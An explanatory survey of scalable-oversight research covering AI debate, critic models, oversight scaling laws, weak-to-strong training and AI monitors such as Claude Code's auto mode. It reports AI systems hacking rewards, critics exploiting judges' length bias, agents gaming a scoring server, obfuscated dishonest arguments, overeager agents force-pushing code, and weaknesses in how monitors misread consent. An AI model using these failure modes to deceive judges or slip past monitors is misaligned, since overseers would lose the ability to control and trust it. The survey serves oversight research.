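Debate between AI systems could let a judge settle disputes about work that is too large to read. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate about a large set of code changes. One AI system writes the code, and another claims that a particular function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The system that wrote the code traces the function step by step, and the other disputes the step where the code calls a library. Their disagreement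 narrows to which version of the library the live software uses, which a person can look up quickly without understanding the rest of the code.

If each round of debate halves the part in dispute, ten rounds narrow it from 1,024 steps to one. This helps because the chance of a mistake grows with every step a judge has to check. A judge who assesses 95% of steps correctly has a 95% chance of settling a single disputed step correctly, provided the honest debater disputes the right one.

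A true answer doesn't always win an argument on equal terms, though. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, put seven copies of an AI model on a panel of judges and prompted some to hold true beliefs about a topic and others false ones. When the panel discussed its verdict, members in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong answer 8.6% of the time. On panels of different models, they gave up right answers less often (11.1%) than wrong ones (27.8%). The judges were talking to each other rather than watching a debate, so these results are only indirect evidence about how debate affects a judge.

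### Flaws that neither debater can find

Debate can also fail when both debaters know that an answer is wrong. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that an enormous number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. The dishonest debater divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Nine of these claims are true. The honest debater can run a quick test which shows that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors or which claim is false. Finding the factor 89 of 8,633 takes moments, but factoring a number with hundreds of digits can be practically impossible, and some widely used encryption depends on this.

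The honest debater therefore has to guess which range to dispute. If the opponent divides that range into ten again, and then again, the chance of guessing correctly three times in a row is one in 1,000. If any guess is wrong, the judge sees the challenge fail and may conclude that the number is prime. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. In this case the honest debater could show the judge the test, but on other questions it may have good reason to think an argument is wrong without having such proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that obfuscated arguments also arose without prompting in earlier experiments.

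One earlier solution required the debater to write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge, which loses much of the benefit of debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a protocol in which the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw in the other side's argument. One debater, the prover, breaks its claim into parts, and the other, the estimator, says how likely each part is to be true. The prover then picks a part and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this process with that part until they reach something a person can judge. If the prover named the direction of the estimator's error correctly, it earns a reward equal to the size of that error. Otherwise, it loses that amount.

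Suppose that one of ten parts is false and neither debater knows which. The estimator gives each part a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks a part at random and says that 90% is too low, its expected reward, assuming a person could judge that part directly, is:

0.9 × (1 − 0.9) + 0.1 × (0 − 0.9) = 0.09 − 0.09 = 0

The prover therefore gains nothing by hiding the flaw. The prover also gets a starting reward for agreeing with the estimator's view of the original claim, which the estimator already doubts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, on average, an estimator can limit a dishonest prover to about this result using computation comparable to the prover's. But the bound on the estimator's computation grows roughly eightfold with each extra part, so each claim can have only a few parts.

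An honest prover can win only if its argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong when each part has at most an ε chance of being wrong. For a proof with ten steps that must all hold, ρ is 10, because a 1% chance of being wrong at each step can add up to a 10% chance for the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies support a drug. If two-thirds of the studies support it, ρ is only 4, however many studies there are.

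The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, so it gives up some usefulness for safety. The reward it guarantees to an honest prover can also be tiny, at 1/ρ^(d+1) for an argument with d levels. When ρ is 4 and there are five levels, that is 1/4,096, which may be too weak a signal to train on. The theorem assumes that the final human judgement is right. An earlier version contained an error in the main result, which three of the authors have since fixed.

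### Tests with human judges

Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears from a single adviser. Usually the researchers assign the adviser an answer, which is wrong half the time. In open consultancy, the adviser chooses which answer to argue for.

In the first experiments, short debates did not improve people's accuracy. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), hired human debaters had read a text that the judges had not. Judges were more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer. More skilled debaters made judges more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancies. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) attributes many of the errors in these consultancies to advisers obscuring the relevant evidence. In later work, making AI debaters more persuasive also made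 judges more accurate. But debate's advantage shrank when judges could read the text themselves, so part of the benefit probably comes from finding evidence rather than from testing arguments.

People who judge an AI's claims often already have an opinion about them. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited people with mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19 and climate change. Debate improved their judgements by 4% to 10% more than consultancy did. People with mainstream beliefs, who were mostly right already, gained up to 15.2% in accuracy on the COVID-19 claims, while sceptics who began by misjudging the claims gained 4.7%.

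Carro and colleagues ran a larger test with 507 people and a much newer debater, Claude Opus 4.5. The questions concerned little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life, and each had one true and one false answer. About half the participants began with a false general belief about the topic. Each person saw a single debate or consultancy and answered before and after it:

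| What participants saw | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy with an assigned answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, in a group that later discussed it with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Debate, in a group that later discussed it with AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% |

The second row shows the paper's main result, a statistically significant gain. But this group started unusually low, so some of the gain may be a return to the average. The three debate groups had about 324 members, judging by the percentages, and together they went from roughly 48% correct to 59%, a smaller but still decent gain. The final nine-point gap between the debate and consultancy groups could easily be due to chance, with about 92 people in one group and 80 in the other.

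Combining several judges' answers after the debate improved accuracy more than having them discuss it, which added almost nothing. Majority voting reached 62.5% accuracy, and weighting votes by confidence reached 65.3%. Confidence was also somewhat informative, as 74% of judges who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right.

### The comparison with open consultancy

People who read the debates were right 57.6% of the time, which is not much better than a coin toss. Without a debate, GPT-5.2 answered about 85% of the same questions correctly and Gemini 3 Flash answered 93%, although Carro and colleagues chose both as judges weaker than Opus 4.5. A person who accepted either model's answers would have done far better than those who read the debates. This advantage doesn't show up in assigned consultancy, because the adviser is wrong half the time and always trusting it gives only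 50% accuracy.

The measured advantage of debate over consultancy can depend heavily on whether the comparison uses right or wrong answers. In a hypothetical example, people accept 95% of right answers and reject 45% of wrong ones after a consultancy, but judge 80% of both kinds correctly after a debate.

| Share of answers the AI system gets right | Accuracy with consultancy | Accuracy with debate |
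|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 80% |
| 70% | 80% | 80% |
| 90% | 90% | 80% |

People judge answers ten percentage points more accurately with debate than with consultancy when researchers assign the wrong answer half the time, but ten points less accurately when the system chooses its own answer and is right 90% of the time. Debate might still be the safer method. Of every 100 answers from that system, ten are wrong, and people would accept two of these after a debate and between five and six after a consultancy. They would also reject 18 right answers after a debate, compared with four or five after a consultancy. If a model is trying to deceive its overseer, its usual accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy on the answers that matter.

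Other methods still need to be compared with open consultancy because it resembles ordinary use, in which a person decides whether to accept one model's answer. Few methods have outperformed it in tests with human judges. In Recchia and colleagues' preliminary experiment, even people who had read arguments for both answers did not outperform the model alone. No test with human judges seems to have shown that debate outperforms open consultancy with a frontier model.

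A different kind of help has come closer. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people recruited online to check the accuracy of sentences that Google's Gemini had written. An AI fact-checker was right about 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1% for the average person. But when the fact-checker's confidence was 62% or lower, which was true of 280 sentences, it was right only 60.5% of the time. Jain and colleagues gave people these uncertain cases and tested nine forms of AI help:

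- Search results and selected quotations raised accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. The quotations were guaranteed to come from the web pages cited.
- The AI's verdict and reasoning helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong, so there was no clear gain overall.
- A one-round debate, with a case for each verdict, neither helped nor hurt noticeably. People did significantly worse with it than with the evidence alone.

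In a follow-up, several people rated each uncertain sentence while viewing the evidence, and their majority verdict was right 84.5% of the time. Using these verdicts for the uncertain sentences and the AI's for the rest was 91.3% accurate overall. This was 3.6 percentage points better than the AI alone, so people can improve the accuracy of a system that is, on average, more accurate than they are.

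The evidence may explain only part of the improvement. The same arrangement scored 89.3% with unaided people, but this was in the first round, before many participants had practised. In a later round, it scored 90.3% with practised people who had no help. The evidence no longer made a clear difference, and seeing the AI's verdict, reasoning and confidence made people's judgements worse. The arrangement also relies on the AI being unsure when it is likely to be wrong. If a system was confidently wrong, or faked its confidence, its errors would not reach the people meant to catch them.

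### Tests with AI judges

Training a model takes far more judgments than people can supply, so developers would like a weaker, trusted model to act as the judge. In 2024 a team led by Zachary Kenton tested this on mathematics, coding, logic and questions that included images. Debate worked only slightly better than consultancy. When the judge could see everything the debaters could, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

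In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found clearer gains for debate over open consultancy. In their version of debate, a model proposes a solution and a critic (another instance of the same model) decides for itself whether to agree. The judge then says whether the solution is correct. The judge's macro-F1 score gives equal weight to how well it identifies correct and incorrect solutions.

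| Debater | Judge | Task | Gain over open consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Abstract puzzles | 14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Abstract puzzles | 15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points |

In the three successful pairings, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. Elasky and colleagues think two conditions explain which pairings gained. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge has to check the critic's claims. In the two pairings that gained nothing, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked much less itself after receiving a critique. Five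 pairings are too few to establish this as a rule, and the tasks all had answers that a computer could verify. But an organisation could cheaply test both conditions before relying on a critic. Further rounds of argument added no measurable benefit, so a single critique may be enough.

Debate gave mixed results on Carro and colleagues' scientific questions. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, which is very unlikely to be due to chance.

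Debate may be more useful for training a model than for checking finished answers. A model trained on a judge's verdicts can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, which is a form of reward hacking. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. When the judge saw only the solution, the model's rewards kept rising while its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. When a critic also argued against each solution, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed there. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%. The stability matters more than the small gain in peak accuracy, because developers who don't know the true answers can't tell when to stop training.

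The critic could exploit the judge too. In early runs, its critiques grew longer and it won almost every time because the judge favoured long arguments. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words, which also limits how well a critic can explain a complicated fault. They suspect that training by debate will lead to such exploitation unless developers restrict the players.

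### Critiques written by AI

A critic can help a person directly, without a debate. The best-known early example is OpenAI's CriticGPT, which McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained to find bugs in code written by ChatGPT. Training it took four main steps:

1. Contractors put subtle bugs into the code and described each one. They tried to choose bugs that an existing AI critic missed at least one time in three.
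2. The contractors compared several critiques of the altered code and rated them, partly on whether they found the planted bug.
3. A second model learned to predict these ratings.
4. The critic trained to write critiques that this model would rate highly.

Because the bugs were planted, the raters knew what a good critique should find. Without planted bugs, they agreed less about which critique was better, and the resulting critics were much worse.

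CriticGPT caught substantially more planted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code alone. Those contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece. Contractors who used CriticGPT's critiques covered many more of the serious problems than those who worked alone. They did not cover more than CriticGPT did by itself, but they included fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints, so their main contribution was to remove false claims. Unaided contractors made the fewest false claims, and McAleese and colleagues describe the rate for critic models as still quite high.

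CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training data that a human rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, a person who checked the answer again found a substantial fault 24% of the time and nothing serious the rest of the time. A second rater without a critique found a similar fault in 6% of answers. These figures aren't quite comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. But they suggest that a critic can direct people towards errors they would otherwise miss.

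False alarms shaped what OpenAI did next. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a later reviewer that can read a whole codebase and run programs. By October 2025 it was checking over 100,000 outside code changes a day. OpenAI deliberately let it miss some bugs so that it would raise fewer false alarms, since developers tend to bypass a noisy tool. Its comments should maximise:

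P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a correct comment saves an hour, checking a comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another ten. A comment is then worth showing if it has more than about a 21% chance of being correct. If each false alarm also makes developers so much less attentive that it wastes 100 minutes instead of ten, the chance has to be above about 66%.

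Developers change their code in response to 53% of the AI reviewer's comments, or 46% when OpenAI's coding agent wrote all the code. These figures don't measure how many bugs the reviewer catches, because a developer may follow a mistaken comment or ignore a good one, and nobody can count the bugs that neither noticed. The coding agent and the reviewer also use the same underlying model, so they may share blind spots. Trębacz and colleagues found that when the reviewer had less computation, its ability to find known faults fell more for AI-written code than for human-written code.

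People may also need to read the critique, not just the verdict. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), Claude 5.5 models reviewed code changes that looked plausible but were wrong. In one setting, Claude Haiku accepted 28 of them, but in 16 of those reviews it had described the defect, which someone who read only the verdicts would not have seen. In most of their false alarms, the models objected to behaviour that the official fix also had. To recognise these, a reader would have needed to know what the code was meant to do.

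An AI critic can look in places a human reviewer wouldn't, but people may then struggle to verify what it finds. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI-written reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. One said an AI reviewer had found a fault in the raw code, which a human reviewer would not have opened, and that the fault, if real, would undermine the paper's core data. Another thought an AI reviewer was right but couldn't be certain without reading all the code.

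### Which judges benefit

The weakest AI judges don't seem to gain the most from these methods, even though they need the most help. To benefit, a judge must be weak enough that the critic can supply information it lacks, but strong enough to check the critic's claims. The smallest models in Carro and colleagues' tests did worse after debates, and the four-billion-parameter judge in Elasky and colleagues' test gained nothing. In Kenton and colleagues' training experiments, a weaker judge was easier to exploit, although an extra round of debate made up for this.

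People seem to benefit from these methods more reliably than small models do, perhaps because people are better at checking claims. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, people who were less confident at the start gained about four points more than confident ones, though this difference could be due to chance. Practice may reduce the benefit of AI help, as it did for the fact-checkers, so a method that works in a single session with novices may not work for staff who do the job every day.

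Some judges will still be wrong however much help they get. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suggest working out what the judge believed and interpreting the verdict in light of that belief. For example, an overseer might approve an agent's work because its log shows no errors, without knowing that the agent had switched off error reporting. Training that took the approval at face value would reward hiding errors. A training method that accounted for the overseer's belief could instead infer that the overseer wanted work without errors. The proposal is preliminary and mostly theoretical, and it can leave what the overseer wants ambiguous.

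## How oversight weakens as the gap in capability grows

A debate or a critique may help a judge oversee a slightly more capable AI system but fail with a far more capable one. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how quickly oversight weakens as the capability gap grows. They had language models play games in which one side oversees the other, and gave the players ratings similar to those used in chess.

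### Ratings for overseers

An Elo rating is a number estimated from a player's wins and losses. Only the difference between two ratings matters, and it gives a player's chance of winning:

P(win) = 1/(1 + 10^(gap/400))

The gap is the opponent's rating minus the player's. A player wins 50% of the time against an equal, 24% when 200 points behind, 9% when 400 behind and 1% when 800 behind. A player who is 400 points ahead has a gap of −400 and wins 91% of the time. The constants 10 and 400 in the Elo formula are chess conventions.

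Engels and colleagues measured the general ability of 14 language models by their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They then matched the models against each other in each game and gave every model two more ratings, one for how well it oversees and one for how well it evades oversight.

They expected both of these ratings to depend on general ability (g) in the same way:

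- Below some level g₁, the rating stays on a low plateau, because the player can't really play. A toddler never wins at chess.
- Between g₁ and g₂, the rating rises by α points for each point of general ability.
- Above g₂, the rating stays on a high plateau, because nobody can play any better. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw.

Engels and colleagues saw this pattern in a simple counting game they used as a check. They did not always see the plateaus in the oversight games, so they fitted simpler lines where those described the results well enough.

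The plateaus could matter a great deal for oversight. If a system's ability to evade the overseer plateaus at a low level, making the system more capable beyond that point won't help it evade oversight. For example, no system, however capable, can make two wrong factors of 8,633 multiply to 8,633. But if the overseer's performance plateaus first, replacing it with a more capable overseer won't help.

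### Why the task matters so much

The table shows the estimated chance that oversight succeeds when the overseen system is 400 points ahead in general ability:

| Game | What the overseer does | What greater general ability improves | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judges which of two debaters is right | Judging, but not debating | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Works out, with four fellow villagers, which player is secretly against them | Both sides, the overseers more | 13.5% |
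| Backdoor code | Decides whether a program contains a deliberately hidden fault | Both sides, the overseen system more | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Tries to contain a fictional AI system for five simulated months | Mostly the overseer | 9.4% |

Debate's success rate of 51.7% means that the judge has almost no ability left to tell who is right, since a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time. Debate looks much safer than the other games because a player who acted at random would almost never win those. At still larger gaps, the rate for debate settles at about 50%. The rates for the other games fall to nearly zero at a gap of around 1,000 points, according to the team's blog post, also called *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*.

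The third column shows more about what makes a task suitable for oversight. More capable debaters didn't win more often. Engels and colleagues expected this because debaters argue against each other. More capable judges did better on three of the four sets of questions, and on the other set neither side improved much.

In the backdoor game, general ability helped the overseen system more than the overseer. The more capable systems won more often mainly because more of their hidden faults worked, and the faults that worked were no harder to spot. So the trend may partly measure programming skill, and it could level off once nearly every attempt works.

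In the wargames, general ability helped the overseer more than the opponent, yet the overseer's success rate was the lowest of the four, probably because the fictional AI system started with a large advantage. Engels and colleagues conclude that a good oversight task should favour the overseer from the start and reward the overseer's ability more than the opponent's. Developers have some control over how much a task favours the overseer. For example, using software to check debaters' quotations gives the judge an advantage that doesn't depend on the judge's own ability.

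The exact percentages deserve little weight. The most and least capable models were only 274 points apart, so every figure for a gap of 400 comes from extending fitted lines beyond the data. The calculation also assumes that neither side reaches a plateau.

### Overseeing in several steps

In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a slightly more capable one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. The hope is that this is safer than overseeing a much more capable model directly. The figures in the table already assume that developers divide the capability gap into the number of steps that works best.

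As an invented example, suppose that the task gives an overseer a built-in advantage of 400 points over an equally capable system. The system that developers eventually want to oversee is 400 points more capable than their first overseer, and each point of general ability is worth one point in the game to either side. The built-in advantage applies in full at every step:

| Steps | Capability gap at each step | Overseer's net lead | Success at each step | Success at every step |
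|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 200 | 200 | 76% | 58% |
| 3 | 133 | 267 | 82% | 56% |
| 4 | 100 | 300 | 85% | 52% |
| 10 | 40 | 360 | 89% | 31% |

A second step helps because it halves the gap each overseer faces. A third reduces the gap by only another 67 points, and every step adds a chance of failure. However small the gap becomes, success at each step can't exceed 91%, the rate at which an overseer with the built-in advantage succeeds against an equally capable system. A long enough chain will therefore almost certainly fail somewhere.

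If the overseer had no built-in advantage, dividing the gap would only lower the chance that every step succeeds, from 9% with one step to 6% with two. If the advantage and the total gap were both 800 points, a single step would still succeed half the time, but four or five steps would all succeed about 88% of the time. A task that strongly favours the overseer therefore helps more than a well-chosen number of steps.

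Even an 88% success rate is poor by the standards of other dangerous technologies. Engels and colleagues point out that US regulators want the chance of damage to a nuclear reactor's core to be below one in 10,000 per year. The risk also accumulates if developers have to repeat the process and can't recover from a single failure. If each round has a 10% chance of failure, at least one failure is more likely than not after seven rounds, compared with about 69 rounds if the chance is 1%.

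### How far the model can be trusted

All the overseers in these games were language models, so an organisation can't use the results to predict how often its staff would succeed. Nobody can say whether an engineer is 100 or 1,000 points behind a current coding agent, because people don't compete on Chatbot Arena. People also get tired, but they can spend days on a problem or ask a colleague.

Some evidence suggests that the task matters for people too. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but often failed to produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. The share of defects they found varied substantially between tasks, while their confidence stayed about the same. Overseers may therefore feel no less confident when the capability gap is too large.

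The model also reduces general ability to a single number, although AI systems are much better at some tasks than others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes their abilities as "jagged" compared with people's. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that AI models designed evaluations for METR staff, who found none of them useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A person may therefore be much worse than an AI system at writing code but better at judging whether the code was worth writing.

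General ability may not predict ability as an overseer. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) found no clear relationship between the two among nine AI monitors, though with so few monitors, only a strong relationship would be detectable.

Multiplying the success rates of the steps assumes that they are independent. In the two-step example, each step succeeds 76% of the time. If the two steps always succeeded or failed together, both would succeed 76% of the time instead of 58%. If they never failed together, both would succeed only 52% of the time. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that dependence between real steps could make errors better or worse. Overseers that share a blind spot would tend to fail together, which by this arithmetic would raise the chance that every step succeeds, but developers with the same blind spot might also overestimate each step's success rate.

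Winning a game also doesn't make the overseen system trustworthy. A reviewer who finds a hidden fault has good reason not to let the system that wrote it oversee anything. For nested oversight to work, developers must correct that system and confirm that the correction worked before they make it an overseer, and the four games don't test either step.

The players were also following instructions to act as opponents, and a model that became hostile through training might behave differently. Planning an escape in a role-playing game is much easier than actually escaping. The experiments took place in early 2025, and the most capable player was a version of GPT-4o, which current models far surpass.

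### Training a strong model on a weaker one's labels

Developers could correct a stronger system by training it on a weaker overseer's judgements, though the system might learn the overseer's mistakes. A strong model trained on a weaker model's labels is sometimes more accurate than the weaker model, an effect researchers call weak-to-strong generalisation. If this worked reliably, people could train systems to do things that people can't judge accurately.

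Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the standard experiment in 2023. Researchers train a weak model on correct labels, have it label new examples, and train a strong model on those labels. They also train a copy of the strong model on correct labels to find out how well it could have done. The result is the share of the gap that the student recovers:

gap recovered = (student − teacher)/(ceiling − teacher)

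If the teacher is 60% accurate, the student 72% and the ceiling 80%, the student has recovered 60% of the gap. A negative result means the student is worse than its teacher.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examines how a student model that is 60% accurate can learn from a teacher that is 70% accurate and reach 75%. It tries to explain this gain by differences in what the two models have learned. A strong student has already learned a great deal in earlier training, and the teacher's labels may mainly show it which task to apply that knowledge to. On this view, a student that makes the same mistakes as its teacher has little to gain.

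A student is more likely to copy its teacher's mistakes if they form a pattern. If the teacher always takes sarcasm for praise when labelling reviews, the student learns to do the same, whereas random mislabelling gives it nothing consistent to copy. *Trust Functions* (2026) summarises theoretical work which found that students inherit systematic mistakes unless the structure of the data lets them correct the errors. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) analyses three common approaches mathematically and concludes that none meets the paper's standards for success when the weak labels are biased. This is a serious problem for human oversight, because confirmation bias and many other human errors are systematic.

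Teachers also make more mistakes on unfamiliar material. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained a weak model on ordinary photographs and had it label photographs distorted in 19 ways. For 11 of the distortions, a stronger student model trained on those labels was less accurate than its teacher. The researchers compare the teacher to a radiologist who misreads scans from an unfamiliar machine. Overseers of new AI systems may often have to judge unfamiliar material too.

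Using several teachers can help. Jeon and colleagues developed a method in which the student learns how much weight to give each teacher, starting with the examples they all agree on. The method did over 30% better than the alternatives on unfamiliar material, and the student usually gave the most weight to the best teacher without being told which one that was. But agreement is unreliable if all the teachers share a misconception.

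The amount of training matters too. In a small experiment in *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025), a student trained on 75 weak labels did about as well as its teacher, while one trained on 2,000 surpassed it. A student trained on 20,000 labels improved early but got worse with further training.

Developers may still get a warning during training that a model is memorising answers, because they can track its rewards without knowing the right answers. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that models whose rewards quickly reached their maximum tended to memorise answers, while those whose rewards climbed slowly learned something that carried over to new problems. The models that learned well also tended to be those whose written reasoning already supported their answers before this training.

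AI agents have since found much better training methods, at least for small models. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two researchers spent seven days adjusting existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap on a test of which chat answers people prefer. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. Their best method recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on coding. Their second-best recovered 75% on mathematics but worsened results on coding.

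The success did not extend to a much larger model. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that one of the top methods improved Claude Sonnet 4 by only half a percentage point, which could be due to chance. They suspect they applied the method badly, but also note that the agents' methods tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they were developed on.

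A deeper limitation is that the agents could submit each idea to a server that held the correct labels and returned the share of the gap recovered. Developers who train a system on questions that nobody can answer won't have correct labels, so they can't calculate that share. Some agents also tried to game the score, and the researchers had to find and disqualify those attempts.

### How fast the gap is growing

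METR's "time horizon" is the length of task, measured in human expert time, that an AI agent completes in half of its attempts. It has doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America. At that rate, if agents can now do tasks that take an expert one day, they will be able to do eight-day tasks a year from now. A checker with one day to redo such a task will get through only an eighth of it.

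The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than their current level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler varied METR's assumptions. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR warned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the capabilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

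Ordinary work may also be changing more slowly than these tests suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's internal data to argue that the length of real research tasks OpenAI's agents complete grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecasts based on METR's chart implied. Real tasks are messier than METR's, which have clear goals and answers that a computer can check.

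Faster progress is a problem for nested oversight too, even though its overseers also improve. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. If the time between generations stays the same, each new model will be nearly twice as far ahead of the last as before. The invented example gives a sense of what this could mean, although benchmark scores aren't Elo points. If the total gap doubled to 800 points while the overseer's advantage stayed at 400, all three steps would succeed 32% of the time instead of 56%. Adding a fourth step would raise that to only 33%, and adding more would lower it.

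## AI systems that monitor other AI systems

When an AI system works too fast for people to follow, or does work they can't judge, an organisation can use another AI system to monitor it. The monitor reads the first system's actions and sometimes the reasoning it writes before acting. If something looks wrong, the monitor blocks the action or alerts someone.

An AI monitor can read everything and check each action before it runs, whereas people would need about 333 hours a day to review the 10,000 daily actions in the earlier example. The monitor also doesn't tire during a session, although language models tend to miss more when the record is very long.

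A monitor's mistakes are also more consistent than a person's. A person who misses a dangerous command today may catch the same one tomorrow, but a model given the same text twice will usually produce the same verdict. Suppose one dangerous command comes up 1,000 times a year across a company. If each person who sees it has an even chance of catching it, about 500 get through. A monitor might block nearly all of them or, if it consistently misjudges that command, nearly none. Such a fault is easier to find and fix than human inattention, but it does more damage until someone finds it.

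### How auto mode works

Auto mode, the monitor in Claude Code, is unusually well documented. As Anthropic described it in March 2026, it handles an action in up to four steps:

1. Fixed rules let the agent read and search files, and edit files inside the project, where people can usually restore an earlier version. Narrow permissions that the user has granted still apply, but auto mode suspends broad ones, such as permission to run any Python program.
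2. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a classifier, which is the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a long set of instructions. It answers only yes or no, and the instructions tell it to err towards blocking.
3. If the answer is to block, the same model reads the same material again, but this time it reasons in writing before it decides.
4. If the model still decides to block, the agent receives the reason and has to look for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode stops the agent and turns to the user.

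A separate program checks for planted instructions in the web pages and files that the agent reads, and warns the agent if it finds something suspicious.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations. An agent's explanation might persuade the classifier to accept a bad action, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly approved it. People seem to have a similar weakness, since the fact-checkers in an earlier experiment did worse when they saw an AI's verdict and reasoning. Auto mode also withholds the results of the agent's actions, such as the text of a web page, because an attacker may have planted instructions there. Anthropic tested a version that included both the explanations and the results, and it performed worse.

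Without this material, if an agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked it up or made it up. But the classifier does evaluate what a command will do as well as how it looks. If the agent runs a script it wrote earlier, the classifier considers the script's contents, whereas a person approving the command may see only the file name.

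### How often it is wrong

Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions. It measured misses on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which an agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user would have approved, and on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data:

| | False alarms | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
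| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms, but it also approves some actions that the first stage correctly blocked. On the overeager actions, sensitivity (d′) is about 2.9 for the first stage alone and about 3.6 for the two stages together. The second stage therefore makes the monitor better at telling dangerous actions from harmless ones, and also more likely to approve actions. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, about one block in six would be correct with both stages, compared with about one in 90 with the first stage alone.

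The 17% miss rate is based on only about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 30%. The 52 actions also came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The test therefore excluded dangerous actions that nobody noticed, and it can't show how well the classifier catches the kinds of harm that people miss.

### Why it misreads consent

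In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user tells an agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the agent force-pushes, which overwrites the shared history of the code. The classifier identifies the force-push as destructive but treats the user's request as permission. In other cases, it treats the user's approval of a similar earlier action as approval of the new one.

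Judging an agent's commands is hard because the same command can be exactly what one user wants and disastrous for another. Anthropic tried a version of the classifier that read only the agent's actions, without the user's messages. It missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Including the messages reduces this overblocking but also leads the classifier to approve more dangerous actions.

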